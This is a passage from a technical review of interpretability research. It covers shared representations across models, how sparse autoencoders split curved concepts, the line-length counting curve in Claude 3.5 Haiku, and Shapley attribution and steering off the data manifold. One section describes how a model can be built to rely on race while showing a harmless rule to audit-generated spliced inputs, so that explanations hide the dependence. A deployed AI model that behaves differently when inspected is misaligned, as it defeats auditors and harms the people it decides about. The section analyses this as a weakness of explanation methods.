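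Some evidence suggests that the shared structure comes from the world. Huh and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Lenc and Vedaldi, who joined the early layers of a network trained on one image collection to the later layers of a network trained on another. With a simple learned connection between them, the combined network still worked well. Huh and colleagues also arranged colours in two ways, first by how often they occur together in photographs and then using language models trained on text. Both arrangements roughly matched human judgements of which colours are similar. But people took the photographs and wrote the text, so human perception could have shaped both arrangements.

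Brains are a useful comparison because they don't learn from the internet. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 brain-imaging studies and concluded that they broadly support the Platonic hypothesis. However, one of the studies compared trained models with untrained ones of the same width and found that the apparent benefit of larger models shrank or reversed, so width may be inflating brain-alignment scores too.

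The large comparisons of vision and language models used models that other groups had trained, so the researchers could not control how much the training data overlapped. A better test would be to train pairs of models on equal amounts of data, varying how much the two models' data overlaps from pair to pair. If agreement between the models stayed the same as the overlap fell to zero, shared data could not be its main cause. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that even then, similar internal structure would not be enough to show that models represent the same reality.

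### What shared neighbours imply about factors

Two models can agree on neighbours without sharing factors. Suppose they sort 1,024 inputs into the same 16 equal categories, and each model independently arranges the members of each category at random. Each input has 63 others in its category, so the two models' lists of its ten nearest neighbours overlap by 10/63 on average, or about 0.16. Huh and colleagues reported the same score, so shared categories alone are enough to produce it.

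If real models shared only a fixed list of categories, their overlap would fall about 64-fold when the collection grew 64-fold. On the photographs that Shi and colleagues used, it fell only 11-fold, from 0.091 to 0.0085, so the models must also agree on some finer distinctions. These could come from combinations of shared attributes or from nested categories. Koepke and colleagues' score of 0.008 on 15 million items is weaker evidence of finer agreement, because most of the matches they inspected at the largest scales were near-duplicates that their filter had missed.

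Even perfect scores would not identify the factors. Rotating the pose and light axes by 45 degrees gives two different factors but leaves every distance unchanged, so CKA and the neighbour score both remain 1. Matching the features themselves is more informative. Bangachev and colleagues paired the SAE features of different models one to one and found correlations far above those for shuffled inputs. But with so many inputs, even a modest correlation can be far above chance, so this shows that the features are related but not that they are the same. An explanation based on how a model groups inputs into broad categories is therefore more likely to apply to other models than one that depends on a particular feature or distance.

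## Whether concepts in language models are directions, curves or regions

The shared-factor assumption suggests that a concept in a language model's activations is a direction, the manifold assumption suggests a curve, and the cluster assumption suggests a region. The table shows what an SAE and a clustering method should find in each case.

| Shape of the concept | SAE | Clustering method |
|---|---|---|
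| Direction | One vector per concept, which larger dictionaries keep while adding rarer concepts | Arbitrary pieces, because concepts combine freely |
| Curve or surface | A few vectors that together span the curve, or many that each cover a stretch of it | A chain of neighbouring pieces, as many as the user asks for |
| Region | One vector per region, with vectors for different regions rarely active together | The same groups at a range of settings, with few activations between them |

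These predictions overlap. Seven features that each activate for one weekday could come from seven separate regions or from a circle cut into seven arcs, so researchers have to look at the activations as well as the features.

### Many arcs on one circle

Suppose a concept's activations lie evenly around a circle of radius one. The point at angle $\theta$ is $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, so two signed coordinates describe it exactly. Strengths in a standard SAE are never negative, but an SAE can still describe the point exactly with four vectors, pointing right, left, up and down, with at most two active at once.

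These four vectors rebuild every point perfectly, but adding more still lowers the sparsity penalty. At 45 degrees, two vectors are active with strengths of 0.71 each, a total of 1.41. A new vector pointing at 45 degrees would rebuild the same point alone, with a strength of 1. If $n$ vectors are evenly spaced and the SAE rebuilds each point from the two nearest, the average total strength is

$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}.$$

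This is 1.27 for four vectors, 1.05 for eight and 1.006 for 24. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs of these three sizes on a circle. In the larger SAEs, each vector covered a shorter arc of the circle, and the loss was slightly lower.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves a version of this for spheres of any dimension. Even if a dictionary already contains perpendicular vectors that span the concept's subspace, adding any other direction from that subspace lowers the average loss, as long as the sparsity penalty is not too strong. The training objective can therefore cause an SAE to split a concept even when the concept has no natural parts.

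Their proof does not cover TopK SAEs, but a tight limit on the number of active vectors also causes splitting. If only one vector can be active at a time, it takes 32 vectors to keep the error on the circle below 0.1 and 315 to keep it below 0.01. If two can be active at a time, four vectors are enough to eliminate the error.

### Capture and tiling

Bhalla and colleagues extend the linear representation hypothesis to concepts like these. In their model, an activation is a sum of points on several manifolds:

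$$x = \sum_{i\in S} f_i(m_i).$$

Here $S$ is the small set of concepts present, $m_i$ is a point on the manifold for concept $i$, and $f_i$ maps that manifold into activation space. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, each term is a strength multiplied by a fixed direction, as in the original hypothesis.

Each manifold lies in a flat subspace, which can have more dimensions than the manifold. A circle has one dimension but spans two, and a helix has one but spans three. An SAE captures a manifold that spans $k$ dimensions if the same set of at most $k$ vectors can accurately rebuild every point on it. The alternative is tiling, in which different vectors cover different parts of the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues call tiling "shattering" when the vectors are rarely active together, and "dilution" when many overlapping vectors are active at each point and no small group is enough.

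They prove that capture is possible under three conditions. The dictionary must contain $k$ vectors that span the manifold's subspace, the SAE must rebuild the manifold accurately, and no two dictionary vectors may overlap by more than

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}.$$

The limit is one third for a circle and one eleventh for a curve that spans six dimensions. The proof replaces the SAE's encoder with an ideal one that searches for the best vectors one at a time and can give them negative strengths. With only positive strengths, rebuilding a circle around the origin takes at least three vectors in its plane, and among any three, two overlap by at least 0.5 in absolute value, which is above the limit of one third. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a standard SAE can capture even a circle, unless a constant offset shifts all the strengths above zero. Such an offset doesn't work for a concept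 that is usually absent.

To study the effect of training, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial 128-dimensional activations from 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres, Möbius strips and Swiss rolls. Each activation was the sum of points on four of them. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 vectors, of which between 3 and 25 could be active at once. If a manifold spanned n dimensions, they picked n vectors and measured how much of the manifold those vectors reconstructed. This score was highest with about four active vectors. The manifolds shattered when fewer vectors were active and became diluted when more were.

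The position of this peak is odd, because four of these manifolds together span about ten dimensions on average, so capturing all four at once would take at least ten active vectors. A second measure, based on which vectors are active together, gave the clearest groups with 8 to 16 active vectors, which makes more sense. The benchmark is also easier than a language model in one respect, because its 48 subspaces have about 126 dimensions in total and could almost fit into 128 without superposition.

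### Features for years and weekdays

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five SAE designs on Llama 3.1 8B, with at least 32,768 vectors each, and examined nine concepts, including temperature, age and year. A few principal components described each concept well. With SAE vectors, accuracy kept improving as more were added, well past the number of dimensions the concept spans, so they conclude that current SAEs dilute these concepts.

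Some details also fit the other two views. For calendar years, most SAEs learned some vectors that respond to the final digit, and so become active every ten years, and others that respond to the decade. This looks more like finding two shared factors than cutting a curve into pieces. For weekdays, different vectors responded most strongly to different days, as one would expect from the seven separate groups that Gupta and colleagues found.

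The curve explains some of the disagreement between SAEs. Bhalla and colleagues found that individual vectors from different SAEs matched poorly, but the SAEs' outputs on examples of a single concept agreed closely. The SAEs seem to have divided the same shape in different ways.

If a concept is spread over many vectors, researchers need a way to find the whole group. Bhalla and colleagues estimated how strongly each pair of vectors tends to activate together or exclude each other, adjusting for how often each vector is active and for indirect links through other vectors. Their method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Comparing the vectors' directions, as Engels and colleagues had done, did not separate three known concepts. Bhalla and colleagues still consider their method unreliable because many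 vectors respond to more than one concept.

### What tiling does to larger dictionaries

Michaud and colleagues worry that common curves could use up vectors that would otherwise represent rarer concepts. In their model, the $i$-th most common concept appears with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and giving it $n_i$ vectors leaves a loss proportional to $n_i^{-\beta}$. Training divides $N$ vectors among the concepts to minimise

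$$\sum_i i^{-(1+\alpha)}\,n_i^{-\beta}.$$

At the minimum, one more vector must be equally useful wherever it goes. Its benefit to concept $i$ is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$, and setting this equal for all concepts gives

$$n_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}.$$

If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\beta$, the number of concepts with at least one vector grows in proportion to $N$. If $\alpha$ is larger, the most common concepts keep a fixed share of the dictionary however large it gets, and the number of concepts found grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, making the dictionary ten times larger increases the number of concepts found only fivefold. In one simulation where the most common concept was a manifold and all the others were simple on-off features, an SAE with 100 million vectors found only 3 million concepts.

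Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. They estimate $\alpha$ at 0.5 to 0.7 from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, but this appears to be a mistake. The vectors' frequencies fall as a power of rank, with an exponent of 0.57 to 0.74. In their model that exponent is $1+\alpha$, so $\alpha$ would be negative and this behaviour would not occur. The frequencies are weak evidence either way, because tiling would itself make them fall more slowly with rank by dividing common concepts among many vectors.

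Experiments by Michaud and colleagues give a better reason for optimism. On hollow spheres, where every point is equally far from the centre, some SAEs could use thousands of vectors before the loss stopped falling. When the distance from the centre varied, the SAEs stopped improving at about two vectors per dimension, one positive and one negative. This is probably because a ReLU unit with a fixed threshold responds to a short arc only at one radius, and the arc gets wider further out. Michaud and colleagues consider varying distances more realistic, because concepts differ in intensity from text to text.

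Dalili and Mahdavi's results suggest that the number of active vectors matters too. On artificial data, TopK SAEs with 64 active vectors used about 8 vectors for a four-dimensional concept and 32 for a 16-dimensional one, again two per dimension. With half as many active vectors, the 16-dimensional concept spread over 647 vectors, while the four-dimensional one still used about 8. Tiling is therefore a greater risk for high-dimensional concepts in very sparse SAEs than for simple circles.

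### Why some layers are harder to rebuild

*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) looked for effects of geometry across whole layers. It measured how quickly reconstruction error falls as the dictionary grows, using 844 Gemma Scope SAEs that cover all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. It then predicted this rate from the estimated dimension and curvature of each layer's activations. On blocks of layers held out from the fit, these two quantities explained 83% and 96% of the variation in the two models, and predicted the rate better than any formula based on depth alone.

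Dimension and curvature are correlated in real models, so Zaher and colleagues also trained SAEs on 150 artificial manifolds in which the two varied independently. For manifolds with at least seven dimensions, dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in the rate of improvement, and curvature explained 9%. Curvature explained 51% of the variation in the error that remained with the largest dictionary, compared with 23% for dimension.

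The results on artificial data show that a manifold's geometry can limit how accurately an SAE reconstructs it, but curvature alone does not prevent exact reconstruction. Two coordinates are enough to reconstruct a circle exactly, for example. Some error is unavoidable only when the manifold spans more dimensions than the SAE has active vectors.

The results from the Gemma models are harder to interpret. Zaher and colleagues estimated dimension from each point's two nearest neighbours, a method that Schulte and Rügamer found to reflect how evenly variance is spread. A layer that combines many sparse directions could have a high estimated dimension and depart from flat planes even if none of its concepts were curved. So the study shows that some measurable property of a layer predicts how well SAEs perform on it, but not that this property is the shape of the layer's concepts.

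### Counting characters to break a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of a curve that a language model uses. Much of the text that models train on has lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict where a line ends, a model has to count the characters in the line so far, compare the count with the width, and determine whether the next word fits. Gurnee and colleagues studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

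They began with a sparse dictionary of ten million features, ten of which tracked the number of characters in the current line. Each of the ten responded to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges widened as the count grew. They then averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, with 95% of its variance in six dimensions. The ten features alone reconstructed this curve closely, with slight kinks.

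A linear probe also predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, although the model does not store it along a straight line. To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the part of the activation in those six dimensions with the average for a different count. This changed whether the model ended the line of text.

The curve has a purpose that a straight line could not serve. An attention head, the component that compares different positions in a text, applies linear maps to two activations and takes their dot product. If the count $c$ and the width $w$ were each a single number, this would give a multiple of $cw$, which rises steadily and gives no signal when the line is nearly full. Suppose instead that the model places them on a circle at angles $\omega c$ and $\omega w$. Rotating the count forward by $\omega s$ makes the dot product

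$$\cos\big(\omega(w-c-s)\big),$$

which has a peak when exactly $s$ characters remain. The real curve is more complicated, but the heads that Gurnee and colleagues found work in the same way. Several heads use different values of $s$, and together they give a precise estimate of the space left.

This mechanism uses curves in an earlier step, but its last step is a linear comparison. The model stores the space left and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't.

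Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve as two accurate descriptions of the same thing. They made little progress when they first tried probes and patching without features, because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They learned from the features which quantities the model tracks, and then used the curve to describe more briefly how it tracks them. They call the added complexity of a description in terms of separate features a "complexity tax".

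Larger dictionaries did not divide the curve into ever finer arcs in this study. Dictionaries of different sizes divided it in almost the same way, although some features did split according to line width. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the analysis on public models and again found features that respond most strongly at particular positions in a line. Automatically written labels often failed to describe what these features do.

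### Regions with their own directions

Shafran and colleagues instead describe activations using regions, each with a centre and local directions. They trained this model, a mixture of factor analysers, on 100 million activations at each of two layers in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

A benchmark for locating information tests whether a method can find the part of an activation that holds a particular fact, so that changing this part changes the model's answer. Three of its tasks concern facts about a place, and the fourth concerns the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column shows results for a method that learns a subspace for each task from labelled examples.

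| Model and task | PCA | SAE | Regions | Learned subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
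| Llama, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The regions beat the SAEs on every task, though Shafran and colleagues fitted the regions to the benchmark's own training examples, which may have helped. In Gemma, using only the regions' centres hardly changed the results for facts about places, so knowing which region an activation is in was enough for those. The same change lowered accuracy on answer position from 80% to 39%, because that task depended on the directions within regions.

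Shafran and colleagues also report that 96% of the region model's description of an activation was interpretable, against 29% for SAEs. The comparison is not quite fair, because the two kinds of description were judged differently. The region description has two parts, and people judged the second by whether its nearest neighbours shared a theme. An SAE description has many parts, and a language model judged whether an existing label for each one suited the text. Moving activations towards a region's centre also steered the models better than SAE vectors did in most settings, but an ordinary prompt worked better than either.

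None of this shows that the regions are separate groups. Models with more regions generally had narrower ones. In a sample of 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours. Shafran and colleagues conclude that several neighbouring regions often cover one concept. According to the first table, we should expect this if the method has cut a continuous surface into pieces.

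Region models also have difficulty with concepts that combine freely, because a model based only on centres needs a separate centre for every combination. Adding local directions reduces the number of centres needed, but may not remove the problem. A region model that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama activations explained about 55% of their variance, while most SAEs explained roughly 85% or more. They also prove a related limit for SAEs whose dictionaries consist of points instead of directions. Each point represents a particular combination of concepts, so no subset of the points describes one concept alone.

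### In defence of directions

The linear representation hypothesis is that each concept has one direction and that a network adds concepts together. Circles and counting curves contradict only the first part. A circle still lies in a plane, so a network can add a point on it to other concepts, and later layers can read the point's coordinates with weighted sums. Bhalla and colleagues accept that an SAE with accurate reconstructions must preserve the shape of the activations, even if its individual vectors don't make that shape easy to see.

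Defenders of the view that concepts are directions can therefore treat a concept as a subspace. This weaker claim is still informative if the subspace has few dimensions. For the 150 character counts, six dimensions are nearly enough, far fewer than the 149 that can fit any 150 points.

Dalili and Mahdavi built an SAE on this idea. Its dictionary consists of groups of vectors, and it limits how many groups can be active at once, not how many individual vectors. Their GPT-2 version has 4,096 groups of six vectors, with 20 groups active at a time. They tested whether the unit that detects a family of concepts, such as weekdays, also shows which member of the family is present. One group identified the member 86% of the time, compared with 69% for up to six vectors from the best ordinary SAE. In Mistral 7B, a single group contained the whole ring of months in calendar order.

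Replacing GPT-2's activations with the grouped SAE's reconstructions preserved 98.7% of the model's predictive performance, compared with at least 99.6% for the ordinary SAEs. Written descriptions also predicted the groups' activity slightly less well. A group does not have to match one concept. For example, one of the GPT-2 groups responded to days, months, years and seasons.

### Which disagreements are about facts

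How many dimensions a concept spans and whether activations fill the space between its values are both questions of fact. Weekdays, months and character counts each span more than one dimension. Activations mostly do not fill the space between weekdays, but nobody has tested temperature and age as carefully. Researchers could settle whether tiling gets worse as dictionaries grow by training dictionaries of several sizes on the same activations and counting the vectors in each that respond to temperature.

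The most important factual question is whether concepts add together, because directions and curves both depend on this and regions do not. One could test this by leaving certain combinations out of the training data, such as weather reports written as poetry, while keeping other weather reports and other poems. If concepts add, a dictionary of directions or curves should rebuild the missing combination about as well as the rest, and a model based on regions should do worse.

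Ten counting features and one curve, by contrast, can each reproduce the other with little error, so no experiment on the model could show that only one description is right. The better choice depends on the purpose. If ten features for the count interact with ten for the line width, a complete account has to list 100 interactions, whereas the curve needs one rotation. But researchers have to find the curve before they can use it, and here they found it through the features.

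The choice can also affect whether a detector works. Zhang and colleagues prove that a detector requiring every ReLU feature in a set to be active can pick out a concept exactly only if the concept's convex hull contains no other activations. The hull of the weekday circle includes its centre, so if texts that mention no weekday have activations near the centre, no detector of this kind can pick out "any weekday" exactly. A detector that requires only one of several features to be active can do so, as can one that measures distance from the centre within the circle's plane.

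## Whether explanations fail when they leave the natural data

When a network represents the days of the week as points around a circle, a straight line between two distant days passes near the centre, where no day lies. Steering along that line makes the network process activations that ordinary text may never produce. Attribution methods that remove features may likewise give the network inputs unlike any in natural data. The network does respond this way to the altered activations and inputs, but its response may reveal little about how it handles natural data.

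### Two ways to fill in missing features

A Shapley value is the average change that a feature causes over every order of revealing the features. For feature $i$ out of $n$, the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right],$$

where the sum covers every set $S$ of other features. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only those features are known.

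Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, compare two rules for filling in the unknown features:

$$v_{\text{off}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\right], \qquad v_{\text{on}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x') \mid x'_S = x_S\right].$$

The off-manifold rule keeps the known features, $x_S$, and fills in the missing ones with values $x'_{\bar S}$ from a random example $x'$. With handwritten digits, this produces images with some pixels from one digit and the rest from another. The on-manifold rule uses only examples $x'$ that share the known values.

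Off-manifold values depend on how the model treats spliced inputs, which its training data did not include. In the earlier example, two features are always equal in the natural data and the model outputs $x_1$. A second model that outputs $x_1 + 10(x_1 - x_2)$ agrees with it on all natural inputs, because the bracket is zero there. For the input (1, 1), the off-manifold values are 0.5 and 0 for the first model, but 5.5 and −5 for the second. The on-manifold values are 0.25 for each feature in both models.

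### Hiding a sensitive feature

In 2020 Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer could exploit this. As Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) explain in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Slack's group started with models that relied entirely on a sensitive feature, such as race. They then changed how the models behaved on inputs outside the natural data until the Shapley values attributed no influence to that feature. To identify these inputs, they used a detector trained on real examples with randomly altered features. A lender could use the same method to build a model that decides real applications by race but applies a harmless rule to any application the detector flags as spliced together from different applicants' data. Most of the inputs in a Shapley calculation are spliced in this way, so the explanation would reflect the harmless rule. Accuracy tests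 would not expose the trick, because they use real applications.

Frye and colleagues hid a feature in a different way. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of people, but its off-manifold value for sex was zero. The on-manifold values were similar for both networks.

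The census result is less clearly a failure than the lending example. The other features contain information about sex, and the second network may have learned to use them instead. Zero is roughly the right answer if an auditor wants to know whether the network uses the column for sex, but the wrong one if the question is whether predictions still depend on information about sex.

Frye and colleagues also ran a test in which the correct explanation was known. They generated 10,000 examples with 20 features, each feature a noisy copy of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In 1% of the examples, the first five features copied the opposite value, and a model learned to detect these outliers perfectly. A correct explanation of an outlier should give its five largest values to those five features. The off-manifold explanations failed to do this for about a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level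 and two thirds at the highest, while the on-manifold ones failed far less often. Splicing causes the off-manifold errors because it mixes copies of 0 with copies of 1, which creates new outliers. The test favours the on-manifold rule, because its outliers are examples that break a pattern in the data.

### Credit for a feature the model ignores

The on-manifold rule's weakness, crediting features that the model never uses, grows with the correlation between features. Suppose again that a model outputs $x_1$, but that $x_1$ and $x_2$ agree only with probability $q$. For the input (1, 1), knowing $x_2$ raises the expected output from 0.5 to $q$, so the on-manifold values are

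$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1.5-q), \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(q-0.5).$$

| How often the features agree | Off-manifold credit for $x_1$ and $x_2$ | On-manifold credit for $x_1$ and $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 |
| 90% | 0.5 and 0 | 0.3 and 0.2 |
| 100% | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

Taufiq and colleagues object that this confuses observing a feature with setting it. Observing that $x_2$ is 1 gives evidence about $x_1$, but setting $x_2$ to 1 leaves $x_1$ and the model's output unchanged. They think a feature's contribution should be measured by setting the feature, and the off-manifold rule is a simple way to do that.

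An experiment that Frye and colleagues present as a strength of the on-manifold rule also supports this objection. They trained a model to predict whether people had used LSD from whether they had used ten other drugs. They then trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 possible sets of those ten features and measured how much accuracy each feature added on average. These averages matched the original model's on-manifold values. For a perfect model, the on-manifold $v(S)$ is the probability of the outcome given the known features, regardless of how the model computes its predictions. On-manifold values are therefore closer to an explanation of the data than of the model.

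No improvement to the on-manifold rule can fully remove this weakness. If two features are always equal in natural data, a model that uses only the first and a model that uses only the second give identical outputs on every natural input. A method that queries models only on natural inputs must therefore give both the same explanation. Finding out which feature a model uses requires an unnatural input where the two features differ, such as (1, 0).

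### Attempts at a compromise

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes the choice as a trade-off. Off-manifold values reflect the model but not the data, and on-manifold values do the reverse. On-manifold values are also hard to estimate from a finite dataset. Suppose each value of each feature appears only once. Only the input itself then matches any known value, so revealing any one feature changes $v$ from the average output to the final prediction. Each feature is revealed first in an equal share of the orders, so all features get the same credit, whatever the model does.

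One of Frye and colleagues' solutions is to train a second network to predict the model's output from a partial input. Yeh and colleagues prove that this network has the same flaw when it fits a finite training set as well as possible, although limits on its flexibility can prevent such a fit. They also argue that even accurate on-manifold values can be manipulated where data are sparse but not absent.

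Their own proposal multiplies the model's output by the density of the data, so that unnatural inputs count for little. Taufiq and colleagues reply that the result then explains the product and not the model. If two features are independent standard normal variables and the model outputs $\exp(x_1^2/2)$, the product is

$$e^{x_1^2/2}\cdot\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-(x_1^2+x_2^2)/2} = \frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-x_2^2/2}.$$

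The model uses only $x_1$, but the product depends only on $x_2$, so $x_1$ gets no credit.

Taufiq and colleagues prefer to set features as the off-manifold rule does, then discard any input outside a chosen region of natural data. When the two features in the table agree 90% of the time, this method gives $x_1$ all the credit if the region includes the mismatched pairs. If the user excludes those pairs as too rare to be natural, the credit splits equally again. The method prevents Slack's trick if the region is accurate, but the explanation can depend on where the user draws the region's edge.

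### Activations that no input produces

Patching and steering raise the same problem inside a network. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple example in which natural activations fill a disc of radius one. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. They found that three common methods also produce unnatural activations in real networks: shifting an activation by the difference between two averages, replacing it with an SAE's reconstruction, and swapping part of it within a learned subspace.

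Such a departure is harmless if it doesn't affect what later layers compute. It can mislead researchers if it activates a pathway that natural inputs never use, because the network may then give the expected answer by a different mechanism. It can also have effects that the researcher's test doesn't measure. Whether a departure matters therefore depends on the claim being made, as it did for the column recording sex.

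### Steering along a curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering works better when it stays close to natural activations. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and similar ones about months, letters and ages. For each possible answer, they averaged the model's activations at layer 28 and, separately, its output probabilities. They then fitted a smooth curve through each set of averages, one for activations and one for behaviour.

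In the first comparison, distances between points along the activation curve correlated strongly with distances along the behaviour curve, while straight-line distances between activations correlated less well.

They then steered from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the activation curve or in a straight line. On the curved path from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer moved through Tuesday and Wednesday. On straight paths it often jumped between distant answers, and near the midpoint, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. To measure how unnatural the outputs were, the researchers took the output probabilities $p$ at each step and found the closest point $q$ on the behaviour curve, using the distance

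$$-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_iq_i}.$$

The last two columns of the table give the total over the 50 steps, so lower is better.

| Concept | Correlation, along the activation curve | Correlation, straight line | Unnaturalness, curved steering | Unnaturalness, straight steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
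| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

An even split between two distant days is about 0.35 from certainty about either one. The weekday total for straight steering is less than three times that distance over 50 steps, which suggests that the outputs were close to natural most of the way and changed quickly in between. For ages, the average is 0.27 per step, so the outputs were unnatural along much of the path.

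### What the two curves must have in common

The correlations are weaker evidence of a shared shape than they look. Distance along a curve is a sum of small steps, so it increases with the number of answers passed, whatever the curve's shape. Points scattered at random in 64 dimensions, the number that Wurgaft and colleagues used for the activation curves, are all about equally far apart. If a curve were drawn through each of two such random sets, visiting the points in the same order, distances along the two curves would correlate almost perfectly, but straight-line distances would not. The researchers supplied the order for letters and ages but read it from the activations for weekdays and months, which makes the weekday and month results somewhat more informative.

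Curved steering also succeeds partly because of how the activation curve is constructed. The curve passes exactly through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, so a path along it from Monday to Thursday should produce those answers on the way. Between the averages, the curve is an interpolation, and Gupta and colleagues found few natural activations in the gaps between weekdays.

The comparison with straight steering also has a confound. Curved steering replaced only the 64 principal components that contain the curve, while straight steering replaced each prompt's whole activation, including everything specific to the prompt. Some of the unnatural outputs could come from this loss of information rather than from the straightness of the path.

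A reverse experiment largely avoids these objections. The researchers chose a path along the behaviour curve and searched for activations that would produce it, starting from a straight line and adjusting 32 components. The search moved the line towards the activation curve, which was not guaranteed, because many different activations could have produced the same outputs. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the resulting paths scored 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months, 0.78 for letters and 0.47 for ages, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines.

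Results from a small video model are also easier to judge, because they do not depend on a fitted behaviour curve. The model predicts the next frame of a video in which a car tries to drive out of a valley. Steering the model's representation of the car's position along a curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering it along a straight line blurred the car or made its position ambiguous.

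The outputs in all these tasks directly show the concept, and in most of the tasks the researchers knew how its values were arranged. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that concepts such as flattery or refusal may be harder. Refusals, for example, have no known natural order that a curve could follow.

### Steering an estimate of a distribution

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a quantity that varies continuously, which avoids the problem of gaps between weekdays. They gave the small model Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely matched that distribution. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations followed a smooth curve.

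They then took last-layer activations from lists with a mean of 300 and steered them towards those from lists with a mean of 700, aiming to change only the mean of the prediction. Steering along a straight path produced predictions centred on 500, as intended, but with far too much spread. Steering along the curve kept the standard deviation much closer to 100.

The curve does not solve this problem in general. When Sarfati and colleagues added the shift for a new mean to the shift for a new standard deviation, the result did not match the activations for lists in which both had changed. A curve fitted at one standard deviation may therefore be wrong at another, and a full map would need averages for many combinations of mean and standard deviation. The experiments also covered only numbers, for which the true distribution is known.

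### Why a straight path might fail

In these experiments the straight path both leaves the natural activations and produces odd outputs, but the first need not cause the second. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on where natural activations lie. A language model's last step, the softmax, makes each token's probability proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of the final activation. Averaging two final activations therefore averages the logarithms of the probabilities, and the midpoint gives

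$$p_{\text{mid}}(y) \propto \sqrt{p_0(y)\,p_1(y)}.$$

Suppose one context gives "Paris" 89%, "Berlin" 1% and "the" 10%, and another swaps the two cities. Multiplying each token's two probabilities and taking the square root gives 0.094 for each city and 0.1 for "the". After rescaling, "the" rises from 10% to 35% and becomes the most likely token. Park and colleagues saw this pattern in real models, where a straight path favoured outputs that both contexts allow and suppressed those specific to either one. This could at least partly explain the unrelated words in Wurgaft and colleagues' results, though the formula is exact only for the final activation and they steered a few layers earlier.

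The formula applies more directly to Sarfati and colleagues' experiment, in which only a rescaling and the softmax remain after the steered layer. For two exact normal distributions with means of 300 and 700 and standard deviations of 100, it gives a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, so straight steering should have worked. It probably failed because the model's predictions have heavier tails. If the model gives every number in this range at least about 1% of the peak probability, the midpoint formula gives 300 a weight of about 0.1 and 500 a weight of about 0.14, which is an almost flat distribution. The excess spread could then come from small probabilities that hardly matter without steering.

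Park and colleagues instead follow a straight line in different coordinates, the average token vector that the model predicts. The midpoint of this line is an even mixture of the outputs at its two ends. Between Monday and Thursday, the mixture gives each day a 50% chance, while the curved path gives Tuesday or Wednesday. For Sarfati and colleagues' lists, the mixture would have two peaks and a standard deviation of 224. The right midpoint depends on whether the aim is to make the model unsure between two answers or to move it to an intermediate one.

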